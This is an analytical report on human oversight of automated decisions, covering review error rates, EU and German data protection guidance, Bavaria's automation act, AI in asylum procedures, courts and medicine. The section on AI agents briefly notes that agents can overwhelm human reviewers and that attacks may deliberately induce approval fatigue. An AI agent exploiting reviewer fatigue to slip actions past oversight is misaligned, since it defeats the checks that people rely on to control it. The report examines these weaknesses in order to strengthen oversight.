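| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of cases | A few per car and year | Hundreds a month | Dozens a day | Many steps in each task |
| Time per case | About a second | Days | Minutes | Seconds, unless the agent waits |
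| Can anyone undo the harm? | Often not | Partly | Yes, until someone sends it | Depends on the step |
| Does the truth come out? | Usually at once | Mainly for people under investigation | Yes, if someone checks the file | Sometimes much later |
| What the person sees besides the output | The road | Payslips, the recipient's own account | The whole file | Often only the agent's report |
| Which cases reach a person | None beforehand | Those the software flags | All | Steps with a checkpoint |

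If a driver needed 1.5 seconds to read and confirm a prompt, a car going 50 kilometres an hour would travel about another 21 metres before it braked. People therefore have to decide earlier, when engineers set the threshold for braking and regulators approve the car. Having someone watch the system is not a reliable substitute. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU's own institutions, gives the example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) of a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while its safety driver was watching a television show.

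An official who checks fraud alerts has more time, but sees only the people whom the software has flagged. Recruiters have the same problem with applicants filtered out before review. If the software misses a whole type of fraud, no alert will reveal it. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, suggests in its consultation draft *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) that offices can mix in files on randomly chosen people whom the algorithm did not select, so that reviewers can't assume every file is suspicious.

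When an AI system drafts a letter, the official can read all of it and correct one sentence without rejecting the rest. She will spot a rude phrase immediately, but she has to check the case file to notice that the letter gives the wrong income.

### When review adds errors

Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that an office reviews 10,000 AI outputs a year and 500 of them, or 5 percent, are wrong. Its reviewers catch 30 percent of the errors, which removes 150. They also overturn 2 percent of the 9,500 correct outputs, which adds 190. The office ends up with 540 errors, 40 more than it would have had without review.

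Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *d* the share of those errors that reviewers detect, and *f* the share of correct outputs that they wrongly overturn. Review reduces the number of errors only if

*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

In the example, the left side is 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015 and the right side is 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019. The reviewers would reduce the total number of errors only if they caught more than 38 percent of the system's errors or wrongly overturned fewer than about 1.6 percent of its correct outputs. The next table keeps the same reviewers and changes only the system.

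| Errors before review | Caught | Added | Errors after review | Detection rate needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 (20%) | 600 | 160 | 1,560 | Above 8% |
| 500 (5%) | 150 | 190 | 540 | Above 38% |
| 100 (1%) | 30 | 198 | 268 | Impossible |

With the most accurate system, even reviewers who caught all 100 errors would add 198 new ones. An office that buys a better system but leaves its review process unchanged can therefore lose part of the improvement. In practice, reviewers may override a good system less often, but then they will probably catch fewer of its errors.

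The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which they rarely are. If the 150 errors that reviewers catch are wrongly stopped benefits, and the 190 they add are payments that arrive a few days late, the review is still worth having. Review reduces total harm when the average error it catches is more than about 1.3 times as harmful as the average error it adds.

Reviewing 10,000 outputs takes about 333 hours at 2 minutes each and 2,500 hours at 15 minutes each, or roughly a year and a half of work for one full-time employee. Suppose the longer review doubled the number of caught errors to 300 and cut the wrong overrides to 40. The office would then have 240 errors instead of 540, and each error avoided would take about seven extra working hours. Seven hours is little time to spend preventing a wrongly stopped benefit, but far too much to spend preventing a clumsy sentence in a reminder.

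The office could also review only some of the outputs. Suppose the 1,000 outputs with the lowest confidence contain 300 of the 500 errors. The original reviewers would catch 90 of them and introduce 14 new ones, leaving 424 errors, and the work would take only 250 hours even at 15 minutes each. But no one would review the outputs containing the other 200 errors. The scheme also depends on the system having low confidence in the cases it gets wrong, and the EDPS warns against assuming that systems can detect cases they are unable to handle.

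### What data protection authorities look for

*Künstliche Intelligenz und Datenschutz* (2024), the AI guidance from the joint conference of Germany's data protection authorities (DSK), has a section called "Keine automatisierte Letztentscheidung" (no automated final decision). Under this guidance, when an AI system makes proposals with legal effect, the person deciding must have real room to decide, and the proposal must not be the decisive basis for the decision. Staff shortages, time pressure and opaque systems must not lead people to adopt results unchecked. The rule about the decisive basis makes more sense as a requirement that the person deciding could justify the result from the file. Taken literally, it would be awkward for a good system, because a careful reviewer will usually agree with the system's proposals.

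Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens goes into more detail, with questions under four headings: the human, technology and design, process, and governance. Reviewers should be able to consider facts that the algorithm doesn't use, understand roughly how it works, and overrule it without fear of punishment. The authority stresses that its document is not a checklist and that the ideal review time depends on the context. According to its press release, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), the final version keeps the four headings but doesn't settle when an outcome counts as a "decision".

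The EDPS adopts four conditions from research by Sterz and colleagues. Reviewers need a means of intervening, the relevant information, the freedom to override, and "fitting intentions", meaning that they try to prevent harm. The last condition covers a failure that the others do not. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt system compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and generated debt notices. Staff could in theory override the system, but management set targets that prioritised the number of notices over their accuracy, and many employees processed notices without properly reviewing them.

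The Dutch data protection authority has been more specific about fraud alerts. In *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), it accepted automated risk selection for taxes and benefits if a person meaningfully assesses the case before there are consequences. Its letter to the tax administration (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025) listed this assessment among its conditions, along with regular checks for discrimination.

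Suppose a benefits office uses software that compares recipients' declared income with tax data. When it flags someone, her payments stop. An investigator then opens the file and sees a red risk score of 87 above the two income figures. She can confirm the alert with one click, but needs her manager's signature to dismiss it. This is how the office does on the authorities' criteria:

| Criterion | Source | In this office |
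| --- | --- | --- |
| Assessment before consequences | Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens | Payments stop before anyone opens the file |
| Access to further facts | Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens | She may not phone the recipient |
| Neutral presentation | Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens | She sees the red 87 first |
| Enough staff and time | DSK | 60 files a day, or about 8 minutes each |
| Real room to decide | DSK | Dismissing an alert is harder than confirming it |
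| Fitting intentions | EDPS | Her bonus depends on the money recovered |

The early payment stop is the most serious failure, because the investigator can't fix it by working more carefully. Once the payments have stopped, a machine alone has made a decision with a significant effect, and she can at best provide human intervention afterwards. The office could solve this by continuing to pay until she has finished.

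It is harder to say whether eight minutes is enough. In that time, an investigator can notice that a misplaced comma has turned 215.00 euros into 21,500, but can't reconstruct the income of someone with three casual jobs. The criteria also don't specify how many wrong alerts the investigator has to catch. The EDPS acknowledges this gap and calls for standard metrics for how well human oversight works.

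### Measures that can mislead

The office could set a *minimum review time* by locking the confirm button for eight minutes, but the investigator might open ten files at once and answer her email while she waits. A fixed minimum also ignores the differences between tasks. The EDPS points out that confirming that a photo shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether the driver is committing an offence. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), written for EU institutions, proposes a maximum workload per shift instead. That removes some of the pressure to hurry, although an employee can still rush through her cases.

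*Override rates* are easy to collect, and Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens recommends them as a starting point for further investigation. They are not enough on their own because they don't distinguish correct overrides from incorrect ones. In the illustrative office, the 2-minute and 15-minute reviewers each overturned 340 outputs, a rate of 3.4 percent. The 2-minute reviewers were right in 150 cases and wrong in 190, a net increase of 40 errors. The 15-minute reviewers were right in 300 cases and wrong in 40, a net reduction of 260 errors.

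As with the daycare ranking, a low rate of overrides can have an innocent explanation, but it can also come from inattention or fear. The EDPS reports that an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95 percent of cases. If the system was right 95 percent of the time, ideal reviewers would have followed it just as often. Fear seems to have played a part in Poland, where public job centres used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into groups that received different levels of support. According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, a handbook told staff that the system recorded every change, and a trainer warned them that the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. The record could have shown whether staff were exercising judgment, but it also discouraged them from doing so, and they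 rarely corrected the algorithm.

A high rate of overturned outputs isn't reassuring either, because the EDPS considers a system unfit for use if it needs frequent human intervention to work correctly. If managers respond to a low rate by requiring staff to overturn at least 5 percent of outputs, staff will overturn that many whether or not the outputs are wrong.

*Planted test cases*, like AESIA's forced errors, come closer to measuring what matters. AESIA would keep them out of live operation, but airport security uses them there. According to the EDPS, software inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells the screener whether she caught or missed them. This is harder to copy in a benefits office, where a fictional recipient needs a plausible employment history and someone to answer the phone. An office can also improve its results by planting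 only obvious errors. And if every test case contains an error, an investigator who dismisses every alert gets a perfect score, so the office has to plant correct alerts too.

For high-impact decisions, the EDPS recommends a second reviewer who works independently, and a documented procedure for disagreements. That procedure can determine whether the second reviewer helps. Suppose the illustrative office adds a reviewer with the same rates as the first, and their mistakes are independent. If either can overturn an output alone, together they catch 255 errors but wrongly overturn about 376 correct outputs, which leaves 621 errors. If both must agree, they catch 45 errors and wrongly overturn about 4 correct outputs, which leaves 459. That is 41 fewer than the original 500, for twice the review hours. The office could get the same result in far fewer hours if the second reviewer read only the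 340 outputs that the first wanted to overturn, provided she didn't just go along with her colleague.

Written reasons give a rejected person something to challenge, but staff can have a language model write them. Requiring them may also favour the algorithm's assessment over the reviewer's. In an example from Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, an interviewer doubts a candidate's leadership qualities, but an algorithm has given the candidate a 9. The interviewer's experience may justify the doubt, but it is harder to put into writing than a number. Written reasons also don't prove what the reviewer could see when she wrote them. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a thread on the European Commission's Futurium forum, argues that organisations would have to record what was on the screen and whether intervention was still possible.

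Planted cases that include both right and wrong outputs are the most informative of these measures, because they can be used to estimate both *d* and *f*. The others are more useful for finding out why a review fails.

### Agents and the missing moment of decision

All of these measures depend on a person having an output to review. An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as email and databases, and the step that determines the outcome may not look like a decision.

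Suppose an AI agent processes applications for housing benefit. At step 9 it classifies a monthly transfer from the applicant's brother as income. At step 31 it calculates that the household's income is too high, and at step 40 it sends a refusal. The refusal is nearly certain from step 9, but an official watching that step would see only a routine bookkeeping entry.

The official could approve every step. With 50 applications a day, that would mean 2,000 requests, or five and a half hours at ten seconds each. People who face a stream of requests tend to stop reading them, which is known as *approval fatigue*. To review them properly, she would also have to keep track of the agent's goals, its plan and everything it has already done. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that current interfaces are not designed to support this. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on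 Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the AI companies Perplexity and Anthropic both regard approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, and work at Google DeepMind anticipates attacks that deliberately induce it. An office may not notice the problem for a long time because, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns, agents can overwhelm their reviewers long before any particular failure gets through.

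The alternative is to involve people less often, at points that matter more. The options in the Singapore Consensus include reviewing the agent's plan before it starts, having it signal uncertainty, and flagging irreversible actions. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes checkpoints that designers define in advance and the software enforces, so the agent can't choose to skip them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes suspending only the steps that depend on the action awaiting approval, because organisations have a reason to cut back on reviews that stop all work.

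These proposals help, but an office has to adapt them to its own work. A checkpoint before irreversible actions would stop the housing agent at step 40, where the official sees a polished refusal. It wouldn't stop the agent at step 9, where it counts a relative's payment as income, because a classification is reversible. Somebody who knows housing benefit has to add a rule that the agent must ask whenever it makes that classification.

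Data protection law already applies to agents. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, applies the usual test under Article 22 GDPR and doesn't treat an agent's autonomy as enough to trigger the article, according to Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*. Linklaters' *Agentic AI and data protection guidance from the Spanish AEPD* explains the authority's "rule of 2", under which an agent should not process uncontrolled information, access sensitive information and act automatically all at once without safeguards. The housing agent does all three if it reads incoming emails, sees applicants' health data and sends refusals. Human approval before it acts would be one acceptable safeguard, but it would have the same weaknesses as any other human approval.

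### General rules or sector rules

A general rule can cover systems that nobody foresaw. Article 22 is older than the housing agent but applies to it without amendment. Under a general rule, applicants also don't have to find out which sector's rules protect them. If every industry wrote its own standard for human review, some would presumably adopt their members' existing practices as the standard.

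The general rules are vague about the quality of human oversight. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, criticises both laws for this shortcoming. Organisations have noticed it too. Respondents to the Dutch consultation asked how to handle outputs other than scores, such as images and texts, and which data people assess better than algorithms, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making*. A rule written for every sector can hardly answer such questions, and the draft European standard on human oversight is also cross-sector.

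Sector rules can be specific enough for compliance to be checked. A rule for income alerts could require that payments continue until an investigator has heard the recipient, and limit each investigator to 20 files a day. But such rules become outdated quickly. A daily limit that assumes investigators read a dozen data fields per file makes little sense once they must check a language model's summary of a 60-page file. Sector rules also leave gaps between sectors, which matter more when one AI agent handles several kinds of task.

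It therefore seems best to combine a general rule with standards set for each field. The general rule could require any organisation that relies on human review to measure how many errors its reviewers catch and how many correct outputs they overturn. The regulator for each field could then decide which results are good enough and how much time reviewers need. This would work for income alerts, because an investigation can usually establish what someone earned. Where there is no agreed right answer, as when an official decides which of two families needs a daycare place more, the rule would instead have to specify what the official must do, such as reading both files and hearing the parents before deciding.

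## Public authorities and courts

Since 2017, German law has had a test for when an authority may leave a decision entirely to a machine. The test depends mainly on how much freedom the authority has in deciding the case, and much less on what is at stake for the person affected. On 2 December 2026, Bavaria's parliament voted to let the state's authorities automate decisions without applying this test. The federal government promises that officials will continue to decide asylum cases, but its bill on AI in migration offices contains little to ensure this.

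### Section 35a

Section 35a of the federal Administrative Procedure Act governs fully automated administrative acts, which are binding decisions in individual cases. According to the text in Lexmea's *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, an authority may issue one only if a legal provision allows it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of judgment.

*Discretion* means that the authority can choose among several lawful outcomes. If a café owner applies to close her street until midnight for a summer festival, the authority may approve the plan, require the music to end at ten, require stewards, or refuse. A *margin of judgment* (Beurteilungsspielraum) concerns the earlier question of whether the case meets a legal condition. It exists where the condition calls for an assessment that courts review only in part, such as the grade for an oral exam. Under section 35a, a machine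 alone may not decide the festival application or the exam grade.

*§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* allows Germany's regional broadcasters to issue broadcasting fee notices fully automatically, but only where the decision involves no discretion or margin of judgment. Households owe a standard amount, so the notices rarely involve either.

The federal act also requires authorities that use automatic equipment to consider relevant facts that a person reports and the automatic procedure would miss. For example, they must consider a letter about a relevant unusual circumstance even if the form has no field for it. A bill in the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg copied both rules for that state's authorities.

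Section 35a is weak because discretion is a poor guide to how much a case needs a human decision-maker. An authority must grant refugee status to anyone who meets the conditions, so it has no discretion. A law could therefore permit fully automated asylum decisions without conflicting with section 35a, even though the outcome often depends on whether the decision-maker believes the applicant's account. The street festival decision would still need an official because it involves discretion.

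Section 35a also doesn't cover an official who signs whatever the software proposes, but another rule may help. An authority that fails to exercise its discretion makes a legal error, and a court can annul the decision for that reason alone. The café owner would have to show that the official never considered her case, which is difficult if the software also drafted plausible reasons for the decision.

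### Taxes and social benefits

The reform that created section 35a also produced separate rules for taxes and social benefits. These rules allow automation if there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. They require no further law to permit it and don't expressly exclude discretion.

Under section 155(4) of the Fiscal Code, tax offices may assess taxes fully automatically unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case. If a taxpayer explains in the designated field of the tax return that he has calculated his travel costs in an unusual way, for example, the return must go to an official. Officials may also check returns with nothing in that field, because the tax authorities' risk filters can send returns to staff and the Fiscal Code requires the authorities to select enough cases at random.

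The tax rule even allows a limited use of discretion. A ministry can order that all assessments of a certain kind carry an additional provision, which the software then attaches. Officials make that choice once for all such assessments, so individual cases require no further discretion.

Section 31a of Social Code Book X similarly permits fully automated decisions on social benefits unless an official has reason to handle the case. It also requires the office to consider individual facts that the automatic procedure would miss. But it has no counterpart to the field in the tax return, so whether an official handles a case depends largely on what the office counts as a reason. Counting every discretionary decision as one seems the safer reading, since discretion requires the office to consider the person's circumstances.

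Both rules use officials' time more sensibly than requiring a signature on every notice. Their weakness is that someone or something has to identify the unusual cases, and if the person affected doesn't, the software usually has to.

### Bavaria's departure

The Landtag, Bavaria's parliament, passed the Fifth Modernisation Act, a package of measures against bureaucracy, with the votes of the governing CSU and Free Voters. The version that the state government introduced in July, *Fünftes Modernisierungsgesetz Bayern* (Bayerische Staatsregierung, 2026), would add two sentences to the Bavarian Administrative Procedure Act. The sentence in Article 10 would permit fully automated procedures and the use of AI, subject to other requirements. The sentence in Article 35 would allow automatic equipment to issue an administrative act on its own. Neither sentence contains the conditions of section 35a.

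| | Section 35a | Taxes | Social benefits | Bavarian bill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Must another law permit automation? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Discretion | Excluded | Allowed for additions ordered in general | Not mentioned | Not excluded |
| Unusual facts | Authority must consider them | Can send the case to an official | Can send the case to an official | Only the general duty to consider all relevant circumstances |

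The bill doesn't change the tax and social rules, because those fields have their own procedural codes.

The state government's explanatory notes described both sentences as clarifications, but two other accounts make them sound like a change. According to the dpa news agency's report *Was darf KI?*, published by Antenne Bayern, an official had always had to make discretionary decisions until now. In the debate, Florian Herrmann, the head of the state chancellery, spoke of allowing AI to make discretionary decisions.

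In its bill, the state government left blank the date these rules take effect. It planned a fixed date, 1 January 2027, only for some changes to electronic documents and the delivery of official letters. Like other Bavarian acts, the act must appear in the state's law gazette before it can apply.

The government expects AI to make decisions faster, more efficient and more consistent. It gave simple building permits, event approvals and car registration as examples. Herrmann also mentioned subsidies, public procurement and the approval of markets, according to the Bayerische Staatszeitung. The government hasn't decided where authorities will use AI first. Herrmann argued that people also make mistakes and that some of their decisions fail in court, and he compared doubts about AI in public offices to opposition to email 30 years ago.

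The opposition parties objected for overlapping reasons:

- Johannes Becher of the Greens called the act a "blank cheque" for AI, with no restrictions and too little transparency. He accepted automation in standard procedures but wanted people to decide where a case takes experience and tact.
- Horst Arnold of the SPD said that citizens need decisions made with understanding, and not the results of a calculation. He predicted a flood of lawsuits that would merely move bureaucracy into the courts. Becher made a similar prediction.
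- Stefan Löw of the AfD argued that only people can weigh interests in a discretionary decision. His party also saw a restriction of citizens' rights.

The government's best argument for automation is consistency. Offices already turn much of their discretion into internal guidelines, such as a rule that festivals in residential streets end at 10 p.m. A clerk who applies such a guideline to 200 applications may be no more thoughtful than software, and is probably less even-handed when tired. But under German law, the authority should depart from its guidelines in atypical cases. If a street has no residents because all its buildings are under renovation, ending the music at 10 p.m. protects nobody. The software has to recognise such cases or send the application to someone who can.

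Herrmann's point about human error is weaker, because where several outcomes are lawful, there is often no agreed right answer against which to compare people and machines. Nobody can know yet whether lawsuits will increase as sharply as predicted. Applicants who quickly get what they asked for have no reason to sue, though their neighbours might. When third parties object to a permit, the same bill would let authorities examine only the facts that the objectors describe concretely enough.

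### Safeguards in the Bavarian act

The SCHUFA judgment confirmed that a law authorising automated decisions under Article 22 GDPR must at least let people obtain human intervention and contest the result.

The Bavarian state government relies on the state's existing Digital Act for protection. The act requires regular checks on whether fully automated equipment is suitable, objective and economical. It also requires "suitable" control and legal protection measures for AI, and permits immediate enforcement of fully automated decisions only if a statute authorises it. The last rule protects people who receive an automated order, because a lawsuit would normally suspend the order. It does little for the café owner, because suspending the refusal of a permit doesn't give her one.

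The requirement of suitable measures for AI comes closest to what Article 22 requires, but it largely repeats that article and doesn't specify who must review a case or when. The Bayerischer Philologenverband, an association of grammar school teachers, had asked for clearer rules in its *Stellungnahme des Bayerischen Philologenverbandes zum Entwurf des Fünften Modernisierungsgesetzes Bayern* (2026). It wanted authorities to label decisions that rest on AI and give people human review on request. It also proposed a pilot project outside schools, limited at first to decisions without discretion, and working alternatives for when systems fail. The bill's new provisions on automation include none of this.

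A hearing before the decision could partly make up for the gap. But Bavarian procedural law already allows authorities to skip the hearing when they issue decisions with the help of automatic equipment, unless the circumstances call for one.

In much of Germany, a person can file an administrative objection before going to court, and an official then examines whether the decision was lawful and sensible. Bavaria abolished this step in most fields in 2007, so a café owner there who is refused permission for a festival would usually have to sue. A court can annul the refusal if the authority overlooked something important or used its discretion for the wrong purpose, but it can't choose an outcome in the authority's place. If software refuses permission and the court finds no legal error, no person will have decided whether to allow the festival until midnight, allow it until ten o'clock or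 refuse it.

The new rules on their own therefore probably don't satisfy Article 22 for decisions that significantly affect individuals. The phrase "subject to other requirements" leaves room to fix this, because authorities must comply with the GDPR anyway. Bavaria could, for instance, reopen the objection procedure for every fully automated decision. Until it makes such a change, an office that automates refusals risks losing in court. But Article 22 protects only natural persons, so if a company ran the café, it could not rely on the article. Building permits and street festivals are also not among the AI Act's high-risk uses.

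### AI in asylum and visa procedures

The federal cabinet approved a bill on AI in the migration administration on 29 July 2026. People would still make the final decisions, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI in der Migrationsverwaltung* (2026). The Federal Office for Migration and Refugees had already begun introducing AI software in 2017 that estimates where applicants come from using a sample of their speech, according to Köver and Biselli's *Automatisiert ins Risiko* (2026).

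The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Migrationsverwaltung* (2026) would give authorities three new powers for asylum and residence cases. They could train and test AI systems on personal data from their files. They could analyse completed cases for patterns, which the bill calls procedure monitoring. They could also automatically compare a particular statement with public information on the internet if they had well-founded doubts about it.

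The federal government says in the explanatory notes that legal assessment and the final decision remain entirely with the responsible staff, but the provisions require staff to evaluate results manually only for the internet comparison. They set no equivalent requirement for a system that checks, for example, whether an applicant's account is consistent. Section 35a still prevents the Federal Office from issuing fully automated asylum decisions, because the bill doesn't permit them, but the section doesn't regulate how much an official must do before signing.

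The government's notes describe teaching AI under which conditions an authority should decide on an asylum application, which statements meet those conditions and how to check the evidence. A system trained on this could do most of the assessment before an official opens the file. The notes justify using real names in training on the grounds that a name can reveal regional or social origin and religion.

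Suppose the system flags an applicant's account of her schooling as contradictory. The official will probably read the flag before meeting her, and may then question her more sceptically than other applicants. If she becomes nervous and mixes up two dates, her mistake seems to confirm the flag. Because the official conducted the interview and wrote the decision, the official may sincerely believe that the system had no influence.

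Officials with enough time might catch such mistakes, but the government introduced the bill because offices can't keep up with applications. The government also rules out hiring more staff, for lack of money and qualified people. It plans to evaluate the law at least every five years after the systems start operating. The evaluation criteria include efficiency and data protection, but not how often officials notice a wrong output.

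Experts raised related doubts at a hearing of the Bundestag's interior committee on 23 November (Nicolaus, 2026, *KI in Asylverfahren*). Franziska Görlitz of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil rights organisation, warned that without more transparency, applicants and authorities could fail to notice mistakes, and courts might be unable to review the decisions effectively. Eric Töpfer of the German Institute for Human Rights pointed out that the bill bans discriminatory algorithms without specifying how to measure discrimination or who should check for it. In an appeal covered in MiGAZIN's *KI in Asylverfahren* (2026), 37 organisations also warned of errors that are hard to trace and contest.

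The organisations want authorities to tell applicants, before deciding, whether and how AI played a part. This would help applicants more than repeating that a person decides. Applicants who learn that software found a contradiction can explain it, but they may not know what to explain if they see only the official's conclusion. Telling them wouldn't solve the problem for those who have no lawyer and speak little German.

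The ban on discriminatory algorithms could still have some effect, as could the rule that authorities must not use results from procedure monitoring to profile people. But the government's own examples make it hard to separate monitoring from profiling. In one, monitoring checks whether authorities reject applications from people with certain characteristics unusually often. The results could reveal that officials treat a group unfairly, but they could also lead officials to distrust that group. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities used nationality as a risk indicator.

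The AI Act classifies systems that help authorities examine asylum, visa and residence applications as high-risk, but systems in service before December 2027 may not have to meet the human oversight requirement until August 2030. Bavaria's new rules could also affect residence permits, because local foreigners' offices there apply Bavarian procedure law when they decide on them. Many of these permits involve discretion. The federal promise that staff decide appears only in the explanatory notes, so it would not clearly stop a Bavarian office from automating decisions on those permits. Article 22 of the GDPR, with its strict conditions for sensitive data, would be a more serious obstacle.

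Eikmanns (2026) reported in *Gesetzesvorhaben im Bundestag* that the Bundestag first debated the bill on 8 October 2026. The bill was still before parliament on 26 November, according to Köver and Biselli.

### Austria and the person on request

Austria's 2026 draft amendment to its administrative procedure law follows a different model, in which an official looks at the case only on request. The draft covers fully automated decisions and *no-stop procedures*, which begin and end without anyone applying. The explanatory notes published by Parlament Österreich give two existing examples, tax refunds for employees and the family allowance that a family can receive after a birth without filling in a form.

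In Austria, a written decision currently needs the approval of an authorised person, whose name normally appears on it. The draft adds a separate provision for fully automated written decisions, according to Parlament Österreich's comparison of the old and new wording.

The existing tax refund shows why the model can work. If an employee files no return and the tax office's data indicate that she is owed money, the office can send her a refund automatically. If she thinks she should get more, she can still file a return, and the office has to decide on it. Requiring an official to approve every refund first would delay thousands of payments and protect very few people.

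The Austrian model is less suitable when people don't know they should ask. If a register is missing a child, the family may receive neither the allowance nor a letter to object to. The model would also be dangerous where a mistake takes effect before anyone can correct it, as with a deportation. The German tax rule is more cautious, because an entry in the return or a risk filter can bring in an official before the decision. The Austrian model's advantage over Bavaria's, though, is that it includes a way to reach a person.

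### Judges

German courts have long used a similar procedure for unpaid bills. A creditor can apply for a payment order, which the court may process by machine. The court tells the debtor in the order that it hasn't examined whether the claim is justified. If the debtor objects, the dispute can go to a judge. If she does nothing, the creditor can obtain an enforceable title even though no judge has considered whether she owes the money.

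The Basic Law, Germany's constitution, is stricter when a court has to decide a dispute. Article 92 entrusts judicial power to judges, and Article 97 makes them independent and subject only to the law. Lawyers generally take this to mean human judges, and the statute on the judiciary requires qualifications that only a person can have. A ministry therefore couldn't replace a judge with software simply by amending the rules of procedure.

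Recital 61 of the AI Act supports the same position. AI may assist judges, but "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". Recitals are not binding, but the Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. The recital exempts purely ancillary work from this category, such as removing names from judgments before publication.

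*Richter KI* (Müller 2026) reports that a group of lawyers in the CSU proposed in September 2026 that AI should process simple court cases, beginning with traffic offences. The proposal is less radical for the first stage of such cases, because an administrative authority normally issues the fine. If the driver objects and the case reaches a court, Article 92 applies. AI could then sort the file or prepare a draft, but a judge would have to decide whether the driver committed the offence.

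Courts have developed tools for several stages of this work. JANO, a project of Baden-Württemberg and Hesse, anonymises judgments. OLGA was built at the Higher Regional Court in Stuttgart to help judges with thousands of similar lawsuits over diesel emissions. It finds features such as the engine type and groups the cases. The local court in Frankfurt, which handles many claims against airlines, tested a system called Frauke. It extracts details such as the flight number from the parties' submissions and helps judges assemble a judgment from passages they wrote for earlier cases.

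Removing names doesn't affect who wins, but grouping cases can if a judge treats a lawsuit like the others in its group and misses what is different about it. A tool has more influence when it selects the relevant facts. Suppose an airline blames a cancelled flight on a storm, and the passenger replies on page 14 that other planes took off at the same time. If the tool extracts the storm but omits the reply, and offers the standard passage for rejecting the claim, a judge who checks only the draft will find it coherent, and the tool will in effect have decided the case. The Basic Law also gives the parties a right to be heard, which requires the court to take note of their arguments.

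A safer tool would show the judge both accounts with links to the pages, and offer a passage only after she has decided which to believe. That takes longer, and courts want these tools because they are short of time.

Judicial independence protects a judge who departs from the software, because the court's president can't tell her how to decide a case. But it also limits how closely the president can check whether she reads the files. The losing party can appeal some judgments, but many claims against airlines are too small for an ordinary appeal.

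## Health care

In Germany, long-standing rules about who may practise medicine and what doctors owe their patients reserve medical decisions to doctors. No German statute on AI does this. The existing rules still allow extensive use of software, and in breast cancer screening researchers have already tested a system that determines how many doctors look at an image.

### Licence, contract and consent

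Doctors in Germany need a state licence to practise, the *Approbation*, which requires medical training and state examinations. Anyone who professionally diagnoses or treats illnesses without this licence or another permission commits a criminal offence. Lawmakers wrote that rule with unqualified people in mind, so it fits software badly. The German Ethics Council observed that apps have sometimes largely or completely replaced professionals in psychotherapy, at least in practice.

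Sections 630a to 630h of the German Civil Code, in force since 2013, govern the treatment contract and determine most of what a doctor in a surgery or hospital owes a patient. They apply, for example, when a man shows his dermatologist a mole and an AI system rates a photo of it as harmless.

| Section | General duty | In the case of the mole |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 630a | Treat to the professional standard recognised at the time | She can't rely on the rating if a careful dermatologist would have removed the mole |
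| 630b, with 613 | Provide the treatment personally, unless agreed otherwise | An assistant may take the photo, but she makes the diagnosis |
| 630c and 630e | Explain the diagnosis, the treatment, its risks and genuine alternatives | She discusses removing the mole and watching it |
| 630d | Obtain consent | He may refuse to have it removed |
| 630f | Keep a record | She notes what she saw and what she advised |
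| 630h | Rules on proof | If she didn't record a necessary examination, a court presumes that she didn't do it |

For publicly insured patients, social law also requires that a doctor order any help other people give with treatment and take responsibility for it.

Doctors can use tools and still treat a patient personally. They use laboratory values that they never recalculate, and ECG machines have printed suggested diagnoses for decades. A dermatologist would breach her duty to treat patients personally if she passed on an AI's rating of a mole without looking at it. If she looks for two seconds because she has already read the AI's rating of "harmless", it is much harder to say whether she made the diagnosis personally.

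The common formula that the doctor makes the final decision also leaves out the patient. The dermatologist diagnoses the mole and decides what treatment to offer, but the man decides whether to accept it, even if his reasons are poor. He can hardly decide well without knowing where the advice came from. Section 630e doesn't mention software, but a doctor probably has to tell him about the AI if it replaces a step he would expect a doctor to carry out, and probably doesn't if she uses it only as a second opinion. The Ethics Council wanted doctors to explain more as AI takes over more of their work.

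### What the profession and the Ethics Council want

Doctors' organisations defend the doctor's role in stronger terms than the Civil Code does. In January 2025, the German Medical Association (Bundesärztekammer) issued its main statement on AI, *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Medizin*. According to the Ärztekammer des Saarlandes, the association's president, Klaus Reinhardt, said at the time that AI could relieve doctors of repetitive work and give them more time with patients, but that they had to check whether its diagnostic suggestions were plausible. That May, the profession's national assembly adopted an amended version of the board's requirements for AI in health care, *Anforderungen an den Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz im Gesundheitswesen aus ärztlicher Sicht*.

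A motion to the 2026 assembly, the 130th Deutscher Ärztetag, used the strongest wording, stating that doctors should always examine AI recommendations critically and that their final decision (*Letztentscheidung*) should remain an inalienable principle of medical care. Another motion, by Rubenbauer, Botzlar and colleagues (2026), called on lawmakers to create a binding legal framework for AI in health care soon, which suggests that its sponsors consider the existing rules insufficient.

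The prevailing view at a 2025 forum for young doctors was slightly different. According to Korzilius, participants wanted doctors to keep final *responsibility*. The head of a screening unit can take responsibility for a thousand readings she didn't do herself, and in principle she could do the same for readings by an AI system. Demanding final responsibility therefore allows much more automation than demanding a final decision.

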